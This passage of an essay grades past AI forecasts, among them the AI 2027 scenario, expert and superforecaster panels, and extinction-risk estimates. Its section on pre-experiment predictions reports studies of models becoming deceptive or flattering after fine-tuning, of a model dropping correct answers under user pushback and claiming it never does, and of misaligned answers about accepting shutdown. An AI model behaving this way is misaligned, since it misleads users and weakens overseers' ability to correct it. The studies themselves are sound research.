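| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 81% | Companies work hard to do well on this benchmark | Borne out |
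| Will OpenAI raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high"? | 30% | Yes | Models won't devise truly new threats | Borne out, as far as Epoch AI knows |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Revenue will double or triple | Refuted |

In two of the four cases, forecasters gave a true reason but made a poor forecast. A model could meet OpenAI's criteria for "high" either by helping an expert create a new threat or by giving people with basic training meaningful help with a threat. Forecasters seem to have been right that models wouldn't do the first, but they were wrong that models wouldn't do the second. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI agrees with the arguments for rapid progress and finds it slightly puzzling that scores didn't go higher. Those arguments supported a high score but weren't specific enough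 to distinguish 81% from 88%.

The revenue forecasts also relied on an outdated starting figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the true figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold. On Cybench, some people argued that the tasks were hard but didn't extend the existing trend. Individuals in the tournament also failed to beat a trend line, though the surveys involved different people and questions.

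These diagnoses are rough. Only a few dozen people explained their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI already knew the result when it read the explanations. Of the 33 rationales about revenue, 22 didn't make clear whether the writer meant annualised or full-year revenue. Some people forecast scores on another benchmark, RE-Bench, above the maximum possible of about 1.82. Stating their calculations would have exposed that error before the result was known.

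### AI 2027, graded by its authors

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives predictive accuracy as its goal and makes many predictions specific enough to grade. Kokotajlo had tried this before, in a 2021 essay about the next five years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says Kokotajlo got almost everything right, though Alexander is his co-author on the new scenario. The post also lists some misses. For example, Kokotajlo expected US restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted never came.

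The AI Futures Project also graded AI 2027 itself. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure is an average across categories of prediction. The average across the 15 individual predictions is 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, and the group didn't want those to dominate.

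The predictions varied a lot in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace on the graph that the group had shared. That graph didn't come from the model, as titotal had found, so whether the prediction was accurate depends on which curve counts as the forecast.

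The prediction about how much AI speeds up AI research was behind schedule because the group had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which developers took longer with AI tools than without them. By the end of 2025, the group estimated that the speed-up was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. The forecast could therefore fail even if the speed-up grew at the predicted rate, because it started from a lower level.

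Some of the scenario's claims held up well, such as its description of AI agents as impressive but unreliable. Its prediction that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead was wrong, since the lead was two months at most. Its claims about whether AI systems have the goals their developers intended are much harder to grade. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* wrote, "We can't grade 'the model was aligned' until something goes properly wrong." If so, that claim is still untested after a year without a disaster and shouldn't be counted as correct.

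The group changed its forecasts several times in 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when AI would be so good at coding that a company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from 65%. But they had also dropped the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power, so the rise doesn't by itself show that AI sped up. Their biggest error was about how much the public would worry about AI. They also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario.

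Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because three ways of extrapolating gave him almost the same date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls this agreement independent, but he chose the inputs for all three. The update also says in a footnote that the authors may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views.

Then in November the group moved its dates earlier, mainly because of the speed-up, which it had previously graded as behind schedule. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of AI 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. All the authors now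 think AI will probably gain this ability in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

It is too early to say that the speed-up prediction has come true. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence. An Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

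Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers evidence on the other side, using data from inside OpenAI and Google on how AI performs at real work, which is messier than tests. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI at OpenAI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. METR's estimate came from well-specified tests at a different company, so both findings could be accurate. A forecaster who relies on either should record whether she means progress on tests or on real work.

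### How the expert panel changed its mind

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters the same question in summer 2025 and spring 2026. Panelists estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 means the technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 means the technology of a millennium, like agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's estimates changed by less than a point, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that, so the panel's overall view hardly changed.

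The experts' short-range forecasts needed revising sooner. When the spring survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, 18 days later, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, which was 84% of the way from 1.5 hours to the year-end forecast.

A similar miss calls for a more cautious reading. In late 2025 the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had together solved three. A model with a 20% chance of solving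 each problem would solve at least five of the 15 about one time in six.

The panellists differ more in their reasons than in their numerical forecasts. In that survey, some attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without extra staff. These reasons imply different outcomes, so later events could refute one without refuting the other. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had 1.7 million words of such rationales to analyse in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which could support a large study of whether stated reasons prove correct.

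The wording of some questions will make that difficult. The panel's AGI question is about whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists, so a forecast can be wrong because the forecaster misjudged either AI or the other panellists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a proposal to also ask directly for the probability of the event, so that readers can tell these two errors apart. The panel's forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) may be easier to check. Many give the chance of a harm under a particular AI progress scenario, so once readers know which scenario came closest to what happened, they can check the matching forecast.

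### Predictions made before an experiment

Experiments on AI models can test a reason within days, but few studies seem to have asked researchers to predict a model's behaviour in advance, and fewer still to have assessed their reasons. In the closest study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 researchers predicted which of two research ideas would work better. Each made predictions in a field they knew, such as alignment or reasoning, and wrote a rationale for each one. The majority vote of five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than tossing a coin, while an AI system built for the task got 64.4%. Both figures are imprecise with only 45 pairs, but the experts' knowledge and reasons didn't give them much of an advantage.

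*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models as forecasters of misbehaviour. The researchers trained 17 models further on 32 small datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The forecasters had to say beforehand whether each kind would increase. On a test set with equal numbers of increases and non-increases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%.

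A method that combined four pieces of information did better, at 69.7%. It used how often that kind of misbehaviour had increased in other models, how the tested model behaved before training, and an AI system's ratings of how strongly the data encouraged that behaviour and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour in general. Its Brier score was 0.134. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of cases, so forecasting a 22% chance every time would have scored about 0.172.

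The method relied almost entirely on the broad rating, not the other one. So a lack of deception in the training data seems to be a poor reason to forecast that a model won't become deceptive, because data that encourages one kind of bad behaviour can bring out others. Chen and colleagues warn that multiple-choice answers are only a proxy for what a model does in conversation. When they used the forecasts to remove suspect training data, models usually did better on the multiple-choice test, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

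Asking the model about itself doesn't help much either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives the example of a model that abandons correct answers when a user objects. The average behaviour of other models predicted how the subjects ranked by how often this happened, with a correlation of 0.37. The model's own predictions had a correlation of 0.20, even after it saw the exact questions. When asked how often it gave way, it answered 0% for every subject. The researchers fixed their claims before looking at the final test data.

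Rare misbehaviour is harder to forecast. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tests two statistical assumptions about how likely a model is to choose a misaligned answer, for example when someone asks whether it is worth making changes that would temporarily shut it down. Forecasts using the better assumption were off by an average of 5 percentage points, and those using the other by 12. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points on the questions where a developer most needs a warning, because the model had never been more likely than not to misbehave in the data used for the forecast.

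For the example claim, these results favour starting from what other models did on the same tasks. They give little support to relying on a researcher's hunch or on what the developer's model predicts about itself.

### From 2025 to 2100

Someone who trusts the tournament's specialists and superforecasters equally might average their median forecasts for human extinction from AI by 2100, which were 3% and 0.38%, and get 1.7%. The specialists gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four AI outcomes. Multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities for these outcomes favours the specialists by about 65 to 1, which would raise the weighted average to 3.0%. This calculation treats the outcomes as independent, but faster progress in AI probably explains all four. If together they provide about as much evidence as one typical question, they favour the specialists by about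 3 to 1, and the weighted average is 2.3%.

Even that assumes people who were right about benchmarks will be right about extinction, which the tournament's data don't support. Participants' accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later also scored about equally well. Their disagreement may be partly about what benchmark scores mean, in which case predicting the scores can't settle it.

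However, a lack of correlation across 38 questions, many of them about nuclear weapons or renewable energy, is weak evidence about forecasts of AI. Short-range results can also refute a particular reason. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% because she expects AI to improve slowly has to revise that forecast if AI repeatedly improves faster than she expected, even if her scores on other subjects are excellent. An AI's gold medal in mathematics is much less informative if her reason for the 0.1% is that governments would contain a dangerous system.

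If recent progress made it certain that developers can build the systems Carlsmith worries about by 2070, his 65% for that premise would become 100%, and the product of his probabilities would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. The superforecasters' product would rise from 0.21% to 0.26%, because they already gave that premise 80%. Rapid progress might also leave less time to make AI safe, which would make some of the later premises more likely, but a forecaster would have to argue for that separately.

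In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi writes that "past predictive failures are not what is important" and that what matters is what happens next. He is right that a wrong forecast from 2022 doesn't settle what a policymaker should do in 2027. But he also thinks many of the people who shortened their timelines after METR's November report should have done so months earlier, and he asks what they had expected METR to find. Only people who wrote down their expectations in advance can answer that question. If someone had recorded a 70% chance that METR would find at least a 1.5-fold speed-up, that finding should have changed her timelines only a little, and a large revision would suggest that she was reacting to other people's alarm.
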